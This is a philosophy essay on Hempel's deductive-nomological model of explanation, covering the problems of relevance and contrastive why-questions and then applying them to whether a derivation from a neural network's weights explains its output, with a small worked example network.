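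But a serious problem would remain even with the conditional premise. The laws about snow explain why there was an avalanche, and the extra premise only adds the description "catastrophe". We would not learn why the avalanche was a catastrophe, because we assumed that it was one when we added the premise. We could add any other true description in the same way. If a tourist photographed the avalanche, we can add that as a premise and derive that an avalanche occurred which a tourist photographed, but the state of the snow does not explain why anyone took a photograph. From identities and conditionals of this sort, we learn only that two descriptions fit one event. To explain why the second description fits, we would need a law that connects it with the conditions, and the difficulty arose because no law contains that description.

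Hempel could reply that the laws cover some descriptions they seem not to cover. If a catastrophe is an event that kills many people and destroys many homes, we can replace the word with its definition and try to derive the deaths and the damage from the weight of the snow, the strength of the roofs and where people were sleeping. This reply seems right for catastrophes, but it works only if the description can be defined in terms that can appear in the laws. Davidson argued that descriptions of thought and action can't be defined this way. Suppose we try to define believing that there is life on Mars as answering "Yes" to the question "Is there life on Mars?" We have to add that the person understands English, means to answer, has noticed the question, and so on, and each addition brings in another mental term.

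Davidson held that each mental event that causes or is caused by a physical event is itself a physical event, but that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. On this view, a physiologist might in principle derive every movement of Freud's pen as he wrote the note, down to the shape of the figures in "20". The derivation would explain the specific marks on the page, which Freud's hypothesis could not, but it would not explain why the marks expressed a wish.

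Nickles concluded that Hempel's notion of an explanation sketch applies less widely than people usually claim, especially in history and the behavioural and social sciences. If the relevant generalization is heteronomic, filling in a sketch means changing the vocabulary. An argument that begins with a knee and a bottle of ink may end up about forces and a glass object's centre of gravity, and its conclusion will then differ from the sentence we wanted to explain.

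Nickles also found reason to reject the thesis that every scientific explanation must contain a law. But the strong problem, at least as reconstructed here, shows only that laws may be unable to explain some features of an event. A defender of the model can accept that and say that those features have no scientific explanation. To refute the thesis, a critic needs an example in which we plainly have an explanation but no law. Scriven's ink bottle is meant to be such an example.

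### Explaining an event or explaining a feature of it

In *Are Singular Causal Explanations Implicit Covering-Law Explanations?*, Woodward (1986) considers the phrase "explaining an event under a description" a confused way of talking about why an event has a certain property. He separates that from explaining why the event occurred. Suppose a short circuit caused a fire, and potassium salts made it purple and oddly shaped. For Woodward, the short circuit explains why the purple, oddly shaped fire occurred, because it caused that fire, but not why the fire had that color and shape.

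If he is right, an explanation of an event's occurrence holds however we describe the event. Woodward reports that Nickles (1977) found this idea attractive but doubted that anyone could make it clear. Woodward thinks we can make it clear if we stop assuming that "The short circuit caused the fire" is an implicit covering-law explanation. He finds a tension in Davidson, who wanted identities to let us explain an event under one description by explaining it under another, but also took causal explanation to be implicitly deductive.

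Davidson saw that explaining the fact that there was an explosion in the broom closet is different from explaining the occurrence of *the* explosion in the broom closet. The fact would still have obtained if a different explosion had taken place there. Hempel's explananda are usually of this first kind, such as the fact that a total eclipse occurred on a certain date or that a rod got longer.

The case of Jones and the arsenic shows the danger of assuming, within Hempel's model, that explaining an event under one description explains its occurrence under every other. Jones died only once, so the death we can derive from the law about arsenic was his death under the bus. On that assumption, the arsenic would explain why he died under the bus. Davidson can avoid this result because the laws in his account state that one event *causes* another, but Hempel could not appeal to such laws.

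### How much of the objection Hempel can answer

Hempel has a good reply to the complaint about the eclipse. "A total solar eclipse occurred on July 20, 1963" entails nothing about how long the totality lasted. A derivation of that sentence is therefore not a DN explanation of the duration, and the case is no counterexample to the model. The same reply answers the complaints about Freud's note and about how much the copper rod lengthened. Anyone who complains that a correct derivation leaves out what needed explaining can be asked to state it in a sentence, and a DN explanation must then derive that sentence.

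The reply does not help with hexed salt, where "The sample dissolved" is exactly what we wanted to explain and the premises are at fault. It also does not solve the strong problem, because a conditional premise can let us derive the right sentence without explaining the feature we asked about. Kaplan's rule that the particular conditions must be basic sentences would exclude the premise about the catastrophe, which is an "if … then" sentence. This would rule out a bad explanation of why the avalanche was a catastrophe without providing a good one.

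The reply also limits what we can claim using the model. Because a law covers an event only under a description, we can say only that the law and the conditions explain why the event had a certain feature, not that they explain the event itself. We also can't use the model to determine whether that was the feature anyone wanted to understand.

Hempel did not consider this a defect. Whether an account removes a person's puzzlement depends on what she knows and cares about, and he classed such matters as pragmatic. He compared explanation with mathematical proof. An argument may baffle a beginner and still prove its theorem, and a theory of proof need not mention the beginner. We could add that a theory of proof does not tell mathematicians which theorems to prove. The comparison is fair as long as the person asking can state what puzzles her in a single declarative sentence, but Hempel did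 not show that she always can.

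## What the question asks: contrast and context

Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may be asking any of several questions. If she stresses "Adam", she wants to know why he ate it and not somebody else. If she stresses "apple", she wants to know why he did not eat a pear. If she stresses "eat", she wants to know why he did not refuse the apple or, in a version from *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, throw it away. Eve's offer of an apple explains why he ate that and not a pear, but it does not explain why he ate it at all, since he could have refused.

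Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple can state what puzzles her in a sentence, as Hempel expected, but that sentence doesn't tell us which question she is asking. It is "Adam ate the apple" in every case. To identify her question, we also need the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives to what happened that she has in mind.

In a 1972 paper, *Contrastive Statements*, Fred Dretske described how stressing a different word can change whether a statement of the reason for something is true. Clyde, a contented bachelor, will inherit a fortune if he marries before he turns thirty. He marries Bertha, an archaeologist who spends most of the year abroad and will leave him in peace. "Clyde married Bertha" is true whichever word is stressed, but the inheritance explains only why he *married* Bertha, not why he married *Bertha*, since any wife would have secured it.

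The best-known example comes from Alan Garfinkel's book *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest visiting the bank robber Willie Sutton in prison asked him why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks and not, say, grocery stores. His answer might have been useful to a younger robber who asked the question in the same words.

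We can turn Sutton's reply into a DN derivation. Suppose that robbers always rob the places with the most money, that banks have the most money, and that Sutton is a robber. It follows that Sutton robs banks. If the generalization about robbers were a law, the derivation would meet all of Hempel's conditions, but it would be useless to the priest. He wants to know why Sutton is a robber, and the derivation includes only the premise that he is one.

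### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, made contrast part of a general theory. He held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He identified a why-question Q with three things:

```
Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ   the topic: the proposition we are asking about
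X    the contrast class: a set of alternatives that includes the topic
R    the relevance relation: the sort of reason we want
```

The wording of a question often does not determine R. If someone asks why blood circulates through the body, they may want to know what drives the blood or what purpose its movement serves. We can answer that the heart pumps it through the arteries in the first case, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues in the second.

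A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives it asserts that the topic is true, that every other member of X is false, and that A is true. A must also bear the relation R to the topic and the contrast class. For van Fraassen, "because" signals only that A is a reason of the sort requested. Suppose a milkman's clatter wakes a man at seven and he gets up. If a friend asks what led him to get up, he can say "because the milkman woke me", but if she asks for his motive, he will say that he had no particular motive and got up from force of habit.

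On van Fraassen's account, some why-questions deserve no answer because they do not arise. A why-question arises only if our accepted background knowledge, K, implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. K must also leave open that some relevant answer is true. Kepler thought that a theory of the heavens should explain why there are exactly six planets. That question does not arise for us because we know of Uranus and Neptune.

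Van Fraassen ranked answers by how probable A is, how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives, and how A compares with other possible answers, though he had less confidence in this part of the theory. To judge how strongly A favours the topic, we must set aside our knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise nothing could make it more probable. We therefore use only a selected part of K, which he wrote as K(Q).

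An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Suppose that the topic is one of ten outcomes that each have a probability of 0.099, and that 990 other outcomes share the remaining 0.01. After we learn the answer, A, the topic's probability falls to 0.09, and the other 999 outcomes share the rest equally, at about 0.0009 each. The topic is now about a hundred times as probable as any other outcome, whereas before we learned A, nine others were equally probable.

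Comparing answers can also show that an answer that seems good is irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, and it rejects Janet. Her sex seems to help explain the rejection. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no difference to the probability that she would be rejected, so her choice of department is the better answer.

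These rankings do not exclude the spell on the salt. Van Fraassen accepted that if we ask for the events leading up to an outcome, even a witch's spell may count as relevant, because we judge the quality of answers later. Suppose we ask why the sample dissolved rather than staying solid, and K(Q) contains the law that table salt dissolves in water but no facts about this sample. One answer is that it was table salt in water, and another is that it was hexed table salt in water. Either answer, together with the law, entails that the sample dissolved, so both favour the topic as strongly as possible. If we watched the witch cast the spell, we are certain of both. Once we know either one, learning the other cannot raise the probability that the sample dissolved. The answers therefore rank equally on every criterion, and van Fraassen can exclude the spell only by restricting R.

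### Why Peter and not Paul

Contrast helps more with Salmon's example of paresis, which develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. *The Scientific Image* (1980), in which van Fraassen published his theory, also presents paresis as a counterexample to Hempel.

Let Peter be the patient and Paul another man from the same town. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the men there have untreated syphilis and that 10% of those develop paresis. Before we learn anything about the two men individually, each has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of developing it. What we then learn about them might be either of the following:

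| | Peter's probability | Paul's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Peter had untreated syphilis | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both men had untreated syphilis | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Peter's syphilis explains why he developed paresis and Paul did not if only Peter had syphilis, even though he was far more likely to avoid paresis, but it does not explain the difference if both men had syphilis. Some philosophers think syphilis obviously explains paresis, and others think it cannot, because most people with syphilis never develop paresis. They need not disagree, since they may be comparing the patient with different people.

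The example also shows a weakness in van Fraassen's way of ranking answers. Suppose that Paul did have syphilis but K(Q) omits this fact. When we learn about Peter's syphilis, his probability of paresis rises to 0.1 while Paul's stays at 0.005, so the syphilis appears to favour Peter by twenty to one. Van Fraassen admitted he could say little about how to select K(Q) and left the selection to the context. But Paul's syphilis ruins the explanation even if no one in the conversation is thinking about it.

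### Comparing causal histories

Peter Lipton proposed a rule in 1990 that takes Paul's actual history into account. Under his Difference Condition, a cause of P explains why P rather than Q occurred if the history of not-Q contains no corresponding event, meaning one that would be related to Q as the cause is related to P. Syphilis in Paul would correspond to Peter's syphilis because it would be related to Paul's paresis in the same way. Peter's syphilis therefore satisfies the condition if Paul never had syphilis, but not if he did.

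Lewis similarly held that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history, meaning all the events that led up to it. The history of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, as well as whatever caused each of these. A plain why-question is a request for some of this information. With a contrastive question, we ask for information that would not also have applied to the history of the alternative, had the alternative happened.

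Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains. But this preference would also have helped cause a visit to any of the other places, so it does not explain why he chose Melbourne over them.

Lipton objected that this test is too weak. Suppose that Oxford had also invited Lewis. Monash's invitation would still not have been part of the history of a visit to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, since both universities invited him. It fails the Difference Condition because Oxford's invitation corresponds to it.

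Paresis raises the same difficulty. If Paul had developed paresis instead of Peter, Paul would have had untreated syphilis. The information that the patient had syphilis fails Lewis's test because it would also have applied to this alternative history. The information that *Peter* had syphilis passes because it would not have applied. But both results are the same whether or not Paul actually had syphilis. Lewis's test considers the history Paul's illness would have had instead of Paul's actual history, which is what matters.

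The distinction between plain and contrastive questions is still useful for chance events. An atom of radon-222 has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days. If it decays in that time, we can answer the plain question of why it decayed by describing its history, including the unstable nucleus that gave it this chance. We cannot explain why it decayed rather than staying intact, because its history up to that moment would have been the same either way. Similarly, if only chance determines which people with syphilis develop paresis, nothing explains why Peter developed it rather than Paul, who also had syphilis. If an unknown factor determines it, the question has an answer, but doctors don't know it yet.

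We cannot learn what causes what from the Difference Condition. Suppose one sample of salt is under a spell and in water, another is neither, and only the first dissolves. Both the spell and the water distinguish the samples. The condition excludes the spell because the spell is not a cause of the dissolving, but we have to find that out some other way, for instance by intervening on the spell and the water separately.

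### Deducing "P and not Q"

Hempel's model could easily handle contrastive questions if explaining why P rather than Q were the same as explaining the conjunction "P and not Q". The conjunction is an ordinary declarative sentence, so we could try to deduce it from laws and particular conditions.

In the paresis case, we would have to deduce that Peter developed the disease and Paul did not. We can easily deduce that Paul did not, because only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis and Paul never had syphilis. But we have no law from which to deduce that Peter did, since most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. The doctor can therefore explain why Peter rather than Paul is ill without being able to explain the conjunction that Peter is ill and Paul is not.

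The weaker sentence "If exactly one of the two men developed paresis, it was Peter" does follow from the law about syphilis and the fact that Paul never had syphilis. The derivation needs the law, and its premises are true. But the premises don't include Peter's syphilis, and adding it would make no difference to the argument. We learn why Paul did not develop paresis, but not what made Peter ill.

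With the copper rod, we can deduce the conjunction but still not answer the question. The rod lengthened by 0.27 mm, of which the heat contributed 0.17 mm and the pull 0.10 mm. If we ask why it lengthened by 0.27 mm rather than 0.17 mm, the answer is the pull. If we ask why it lengthened by 0.27 mm rather than 0.10 mm, the answer is the heat. Now consider the two conjunctions:

- The rod lengthened by 0.27 mm and not by 0.17 mm.
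- The rod lengthened by 0.27 mm and not by 0.10 mm.

Both follow by arithmetic from the figure of 0.27 mm, which we derive from the rise in temperature, the stress and the laws for their joint effect. The two questions have different answers, but the derivation uses the same premises for both and does not show whether the heat or the pull answers each one. The relevance objection therefore applies even when every premise helped to produce the event.

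A defender of the DN model can answer by running the derivation more than once. If we leave out the pull, the laws give a lengthening of 0.17 mm, and if we leave out the heat, they give 0.10 mm. Comparing these results with the original shows which factor answers each question. This works and uses only derivations from laws. However, the explanation now consists of a comparison between derivations, and we have to know that we can remove the pull without changing the temperature.

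### Whether anything can explain anything

Van Fraassen thought that context could even reverse the direction of explanation, and he illustrated this with a story. A guest is having tea on a terrace in France when the shadow of a tower reaches it. His host, the Chevalier, says that he built the tower in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. In his version, the height of the tower explains the length of the shadow. That night a maid tells the guest that the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved, and that he made it high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace, where he had first declared his love, at every sunset. In her version, van Fraassen suggests, the shadow explains the height.

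But in the maid's version, the Chevalier's vow explains the height, and he made it before the tower cast any shadow. If clouds had covered the sun from the day the builders finished, the tower would have been just as high. The story illustrates how the same question can lead us to different parts of a tower's history, but it does not show that a shadow can explain the height of the thing that casts it.

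Kitcher and Salmon had a more general objection, which they published in 1987 in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. The formal theory places no restriction on the relevance relation R, so for any two true propositions there is a context in which one is the core of the only explanation of the other. We can see how this works by explaining why the salt dissolved, rather than staying solid, with the eruption of Vesuvius. Let A be the following proposition:

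- A: Vesuvius erupted in A.D. 79, and if it erupted then, the salt dissolved.

In standard logic, the "if … then" part is true simply because the salt dissolved. Let R be a relation that only A bears to this topic and contrast class. Then A is the core of a direct answer. We are certain of A, it entails that the salt dissolved, and it has no rivals, so the answer comes first in all three of van Fraassen's rankings. The example of the Eiffel Tower and Mount Everest uses a similar trick.

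Kitcher and Salmon gave a less artificial example. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, rather than on another day of that year, and wants an answer in terms of astral influence. An astrologer might give a true description of the positions of the stars and planets and use his theory to derive the date. Kitcher and Salmon held that we should reject the question because, by the standards of present science, astral influence does not exist. They also held that van Fraassen had no way to reject it.

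Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen with a reply they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen did restrict relevance in his book, writing that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the context then selects among them. Since no accepted theory includes astral influence, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy just as his critics do. He could reject the relation in the Vesuvius example for the same reason.

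Lloyd and Anderson go further and argue that a stronger notion of objective relevance would make no difference to how we explain things. To find out whether smoking is relevant to lung cancer, we can only consult our best theories. If our theories exclude a connection, we may reject a question about it, and if they leave the matter open, we should say that we do not know. A philosopher who believes that relevance is a fact independent of our theories will give the same advice.

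Lloyd and Anderson are right about the advice. But an astrologer in 1500, whose best theories included the influence of the planets, had no reason to reject questions about that influence either. On their account, he followed the practice correctly. We still want to say that the planets had nothing to do with the deaths he used them to explain, and that this was as true in 1500 as it is now. Hempel and Oppenheim could say this because they required an explanation's premises to be true.

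Kitcher and Salmon argued that van Fraassen faces a dilemma over whether to restrict what counts as relevant. Van Fraassen held that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is correct about what we can observe, and that its power to explain is no further reason to think it true. Kitcher and Salmon's objection was that without a restriction, anything can explain anything, but with an adequate one, a theory can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which van Fraassen wanted to deny. Lloyd and Anderson reply that he needs only the relations that accepted theories treat as objective.

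That reply assumes that a theory specifies which factors are relevant. But the law about table salt entails the generalization about hexed salt without identifying the spell as irrelevant. Appealing to "whatever science counts as relevant" also doesn't explain what makes a condition irrelevant.

### Hempel's division and Railton's ideal text

Hempel would have assigned much of this to pragmatics, the study of how explanations serve particular people, rather than to the logic of explanation. He knew that people often ask why something happened because they expected something else. In one of his examples, a guest's teaspoon melts in a cup of hot punch. A friend asks how this could happen, believing that no metal melts at so low a temperature. Some metals do, including Wood's alloy, and practical jokers use spoons made of it. The friend may need to hear that his assumption about metals was false,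 but the derivation of the melting from the alloy's properties is correct whatever he believed.

Hempel also recalled a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. The man needed to hear only this fact, but Hempel held that we still need the laws governing thermostats to show why it explains the cold.

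Hempel's division is right about puzzlement, but contrast falls partly on each side of it. Which alternatives the man has in mind depends on him, but whether an answer is correct given those alternatives does not. Suppose he asks why the house gets cold on evenings when he watches television rather than on equally frosty evenings when he does not. The warm television is a correct answer and the frost is not, whatever he finds satisfying. This is as objective as whether a proof establishes a given theorem. Hempel could have accepted it by treating the contrast class as part of what we have to explain, but he would then have needed a rule for answering contrastive questions, because deducing "P and not Q" is not enough to answer them.

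Railton's account still relies on derivations from laws, but he did not expect anyone to produce a complete one. In a 1981 paper he supposed that every event has an ideal explanatory text. As Lewis describes it, the text consists of DN arguments linked like the proofs in a mathematics book, with the conclusion of one serving as a premise of the next, until we reach the event or its probability. We explain the event by giving some information about this text, and the question determines which part we want. Salmon welcomed the proposal because it separates relevance from interest. The text contains everything relevant, and people's interests affect only what they take from it.

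Railton's view improves on the demand for a complete derivation. Lewis replied to Hempel's comparison with the treasure note that explanation is more like searching for coins that a shipwreck scattered across the sea floor. We will never find them all, but each one is worth having and may help us find others. On this view, people who knew a lot about causes could explain things even if they never stated a law correctly.

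However, Railton's definition of explanatory information seems to count a barometer reading as explanatory information about a storm, although he agreed that derivations from symptoms do not explain. As Lloyd and Anderson quote the definition, a statement provides such information to the extent that it would reduce our uncertainty about what the ideal text contains. The ideal text for a storm includes the fall in atmospheric pressure and omits the barometer. But anyone who knows how barometers work can infer the fall in pressure from the reading, and so learn something about the text.

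He could require the statement to report part of the text, not merely give evidence of what is in it. But we also want to count some statements about what the text leaves out as explanatory. In one of Lewis's examples, a CIA man is present when a foreign dignitary drops dead, and someone asks why he was there. If his presence was a coincidence, the helpful answer is that no plot was involved, which reports no part of the history. A rule that excludes the barometer but keeps this answer would have to distinguish information about causes from evidence for them.

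The size of the text causes another difficulty. According to Lewis, the history of a car crash includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. If Railton's text is equally thorough, mentioning the grandmother's birth gives some explanatory information, and even an expert's account of the crash covers very little of the text. Railton accepted that we often cannot say how much information an explanation carries, since nobody has the full text to compare it with. He also had no satisfactory way to measure the amount.

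A single text also cannot answer every contrastive question. The text for Peter's paresis includes his syphilis but contains nothing about Paul, so we have to consult Paul's medical history as well. Lewis's journey is a harder case because he never visited Oxford in 1979. There is no text for that visit, so we have to work out what its history would have been.

Finally, the ideal text must exclude the derivations about hexed salt and about Jones and the arsenic. Railton knew this and did not count every correct DN argument as explanatory. According to Lewis, Railton stated the further constraints in causal terms. We can then use the question to select from arguments that are already relevant, but Railton still needs a way to decide which arguments are relevant.

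### What the asker decides

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen quotes Norwood Russell Hanson on a fatal road accident. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen argues that in a certain sense we cannot combine these answers. The planner keeps the brakes as they were and imagines a clear view of the road, whereas the carriage-builder keeps the shrubbery as it was and imagines better brakes.

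We cannot make both comparisons at once, but both can be true. A clear view would have prevented the accident even with those brakes, and good brakes would have prevented it even with that shrubbery. Lewis draws the better conclusion that people who name different causes of a crash usually agree about what its history contains, but differ about which part matters for their purposes.

The person who asks decides what to ask about, which alternatives to compare it with, what to take for granted, how much detail she needs, and whether she wants a mechanism, a motive or a function. But the planner's interest in shrubbery did not make it block the driver's view. If the driver could see over the shrubbery, the planner is wrong about the accident, even if it was reasonable for him to look into it.

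Someone might likewise ask why Jones died that day and his brother did not. If the brother ate no arsenic and no bus hit him, both the arsenic and the bus distinguish Jones from his brother. But only the bus killed Jones, whichever alternatives the question contrasts with his death. If she asks instead why the pathologist found arsenic in Jones's stomach, the right answer is that Jones had eaten a pound of it.

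## Deriving a neural network's output from its weights

A neural network allows the full derivation that Hempel had in mind, which we never see for a knee overturning an ink bottle because nobody can list all the conditions under which that happens. Anyone who has a copy of the network and its input can derive the output completely, one multiplication at a time. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers still do not understand neural networks, even though they know every number in them and can repeat any experiment on them perfectly.

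A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. If the input is an image, the first list gives the brightness of each pixel. The program passes these numbers through a series of layers, each made up of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results along with a constant. It then applies a simple operation to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, often one score for each category, in which case the category with the highest score becomes the label. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly so that the outputs better fit a large set of examples.

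The following network is small enough to work through on paper. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and x₃ is a whole number from 0 to 3. It has two units in the middle, h₁ and h₂, and produces a score y:

```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x₃ − 2)
y  = 2h₁ + h₂
label: "dense" if y > 1, otherwise "not dense"
```

Here "max(0, z)" means z or 0, whichever is larger. For the input (1, 1, 1), the derivation runs:

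1. h₁ = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1.
2. h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2) = 0.
3. y = 2 × 1 + 0 = 2.
4. Since 2 > 1, the label is "dense".

### Complexity and explanation

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that a derivation of this kind explains the output of any network, however large. Their example is a program that researchers from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital developed to assess mammograms for dense breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. It uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design for classifying images. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms to classify breast tissue as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. It agreed with experts on 77% of 8,977 test images and 90% of the time in later use at the hospital.

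To explain why the program put a certain image in a certain category, Erasmus and colleagues would list all the weights, the connections between the units, and the numbers that encode the image. Together with the rule that the program chooses the most probable category, these premises entail the classification. (They also list the output value among the premises, which must be a slip. If we already had the output, we would not need the weights to derive it.)

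This argument rests on what Erasmus and colleagues call the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. If a conclusion follows from a law and some observations, it still follows when we replace the law with a hundred laws that jointly entail it, so we still have a DN explanation. Complexity instead reduces understanding, which depends partly on the person. An engineer may understand an explanation that means nothing to a radiologist. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that people who say networks cannot be explained should instead say that the explanations are hard to understand. They make the same case for statistical, causal and mechanistic accounts of explanation.

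The thesis is correct about entailment, and it fits Hempel's remark that a proof can baffle a beginner and still be a proof. But a derivation can also go wrong by citing something irrelevant, and Erasmus and colleagues discuss this only briefly. They concede that adding claims about hexed salt to an explanation of why salt dissolves may make it much worse, but hold that it remains an explanation. They say it would stop being an explanation if we replaced the law that all salt dissolves with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", because that claim is false.

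Kyburg's derivation fits neither description, because its only law is about hexed salt and is true. It therefore counts as an explanation by the criteria of Erasmus and colleagues.

### Whether a list of weights can be a law

In *Axe the X in XAI* (short for "explainable AI"), Páez argues that the derivation fails to meet even Hempel's own conditions. Hempel did not accept a list of particular facts as a law, and a description of a trained network is such a list: this weight is 2, that weight is 1, and so on. Páez thinks this alone refutes Erasmus and colleagues.

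He is right about the list. But Hempel's schema has a place for particular facts, and we can put the weights there:

- L: Whenever a machine of this design stores weights w and receives input x, it displays the label that the formula gives for w and x.
- C₁: This machine stores the weights of the three-input network.
- C₂: It received the input (1, 1, 1).
- E: It displayed "dense".

L covers every machine of the design, every set of weights and every run, including runs that never take place. It supports the claim that the machine would have displayed "not dense" if x₁ had been 0. Páez also objects that a trained network serves one narrow purpose, but that applies to the weights in C₁, not to L. Earlier in the same chapter, he compares a trained model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, which is hard to reconcile with his view that there is nothing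 general in it.

A better reason to doubt L is that it may not be about the physical world. According to Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, a network is a mathematical object. Computers run it, but it is not the same thing as any process in them, so strictly speaking nothing in the network causes anything. It is a truth of arithmetic that the formula gives 2 for (1, 1, 1), and no experiment could test it. A derivation of this result would fail Hempel and Oppenheim's third condition, that the premises have empirical content.

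However, a particular computer displaying "dense" on a particular morning is an event, and a faulty memory chip could prevent it. As it stands, L is false, because some machines break down. We can restrict L to machines in working order, as long as we define "in working order" in terms of the hardware. If it only meant "following the formula", L would be true by definition. With the hardware definition, we have a DN explanation of what appeared on the screen.

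In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "straightforward explanation" for a record of every step in the network's computation of an output from one input. They accept it as valid but deny that it is nomological, because it provides no general laws. They are right about the record. "h₁ was 1, h₂ was 0 and y was 2" reports a single run and includes the score, so we need no law to obtain the score from it. The derivation from L does need a law, and L also applies to other inputs.

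Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, rejects DN explanations of networks for another reason. Scientists normally start with a testable theory, whereas training produces a network's function with no theory behind it. This matters if we want the network to explain something about the world, such as why a woman's breast tissue is dense, but not if we want to know why the computer displayed "dense", because L is about computers.

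Beisbart takes up the question about the world in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). One of his examples is a network that predicts the weather from earlier measurements. We can turn its prediction into an argument with two premises. The first states the measurements, and the second states that later weather depends on them in the way the network's function specifies. Beisbart argues that scientists who have merely trained the network cannot tell whether the second premise contains a law, a cause or a mechanism. They can tell with an ordinary weather simulation, because they built it from the equations of fluid flow. A derivation from weights may therefore explain a forecast without explaining the weather. Similarly, a doctor who asks why a scan is "dense" may be asking about the patient rather than the network.

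### Whether anyone can know the weights

Páez's second objection is based on the condition that the premises be true. He claims that nobody can verify which weights are at work in the hidden layers, the ones between the input and the output. He supports this by quoting a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, which defines a model as identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually are not identifiable. In our small network, for instance, swapping h₁ and h₂, along with their weights, gives a different list of weights with exactly the same outputs.

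But the textbook is about inferring the weights from data. If we have the file that contains the weights, we can read them, and we can run the network to check that every unit produces the number we derived for it. Many developers publish these files. When a company keeps its weights secret, its own engineers can still check the premises, though outsiders cannot. In any case, Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises to be true but did not require that everyone be able to verify them.

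In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) experimented with equivalent networks of this kind. They planted relationships in data on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, such as a laboratory value that raises the risk of death only above a threshold, and trained small networks to predict deaths. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to work out from the weights what each network had learned. In two networks with 105 weights each, they shuffled the hidden units and reversed the signs of half of them. This changed every weight but none of the outputs, because each reversal before a unit cancelled a reversal after it. Astra found the same relationships as before, at almost the same strengths, which went from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other.

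The original and the shuffled network need different derivations, each with true premises about its own weights. But each input matters by the same amount in both networks. Even if Páez were right that we can never find out which of several equivalent networks produced an output, we could still find out which inputs were relevant to it.

### Many premises for few conclusions

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that the derivation is a DN explanation but argues that it fails on Kitcher's account, under which good explanations derive many conclusions from few patterns. The mammogram program only classifies breast tissue, so it yields a narrow range of conclusions. The derivation also needs an enormous number of premises if we count each weight as one; a ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million. Prasetya grants that the pattern is stringent, because only numbers that represent pixels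 can fill its blanks, but concludes that complexity can leave an output without an explanation, at least on Kitcher's account.

In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answer that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, even if it contributes less to our understanding. This is consistent with their earlier position, but it gives up the "winner-take-all" view that Kitcher needs in order to rule out the hexed salt explanation.

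Erasmus and Brunet also argue that we should judge unification by whole theories, not single explanations, and that AI research does reuse the same patterns. For example, the ResNet-18 design can sort pictures into more than 1,000 categories, and they infer from this that information about one design helps to explain many different results.

This second answer suggests a better one. To derive the orbits of 10,000 asteroids from Newton's laws, we need 10,000 masses and even more positions and velocities, but nobody counts these as additional patterns, because they only fill in the pattern's blanks. L likewise has a blank for the weights, so one pattern covers every ResNet-18, and the 11 million numbers fill the blank. Prasetya warns against reducing the number of premises by joining them into one long conjunction, but filling a blank with the weights doesn't do that.

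But part of his objection still holds. Buijsman cites mathematical results showing that several types of network can approximate practically any function, so with suitable weights, a pattern like L would fit almost any way of labelling scans, including absurd ones. L unifies what computers do with the weights they store, but it is no more about breast tissue than about any other subject.

### What the derivation omits

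Suppose that Erasmus and colleagues are right and the derivation for (1, 1, 1) is a DN explanation. We can now check whether its premises are relevant, because our network has only 16 possible inputs:

| | x₃ = 0, 1 or 2 | x₃ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ = 1 | score 2, "dense" | score 3, "dense" |
| x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0 | score 0, "not dense" | score 1, "not dense" |

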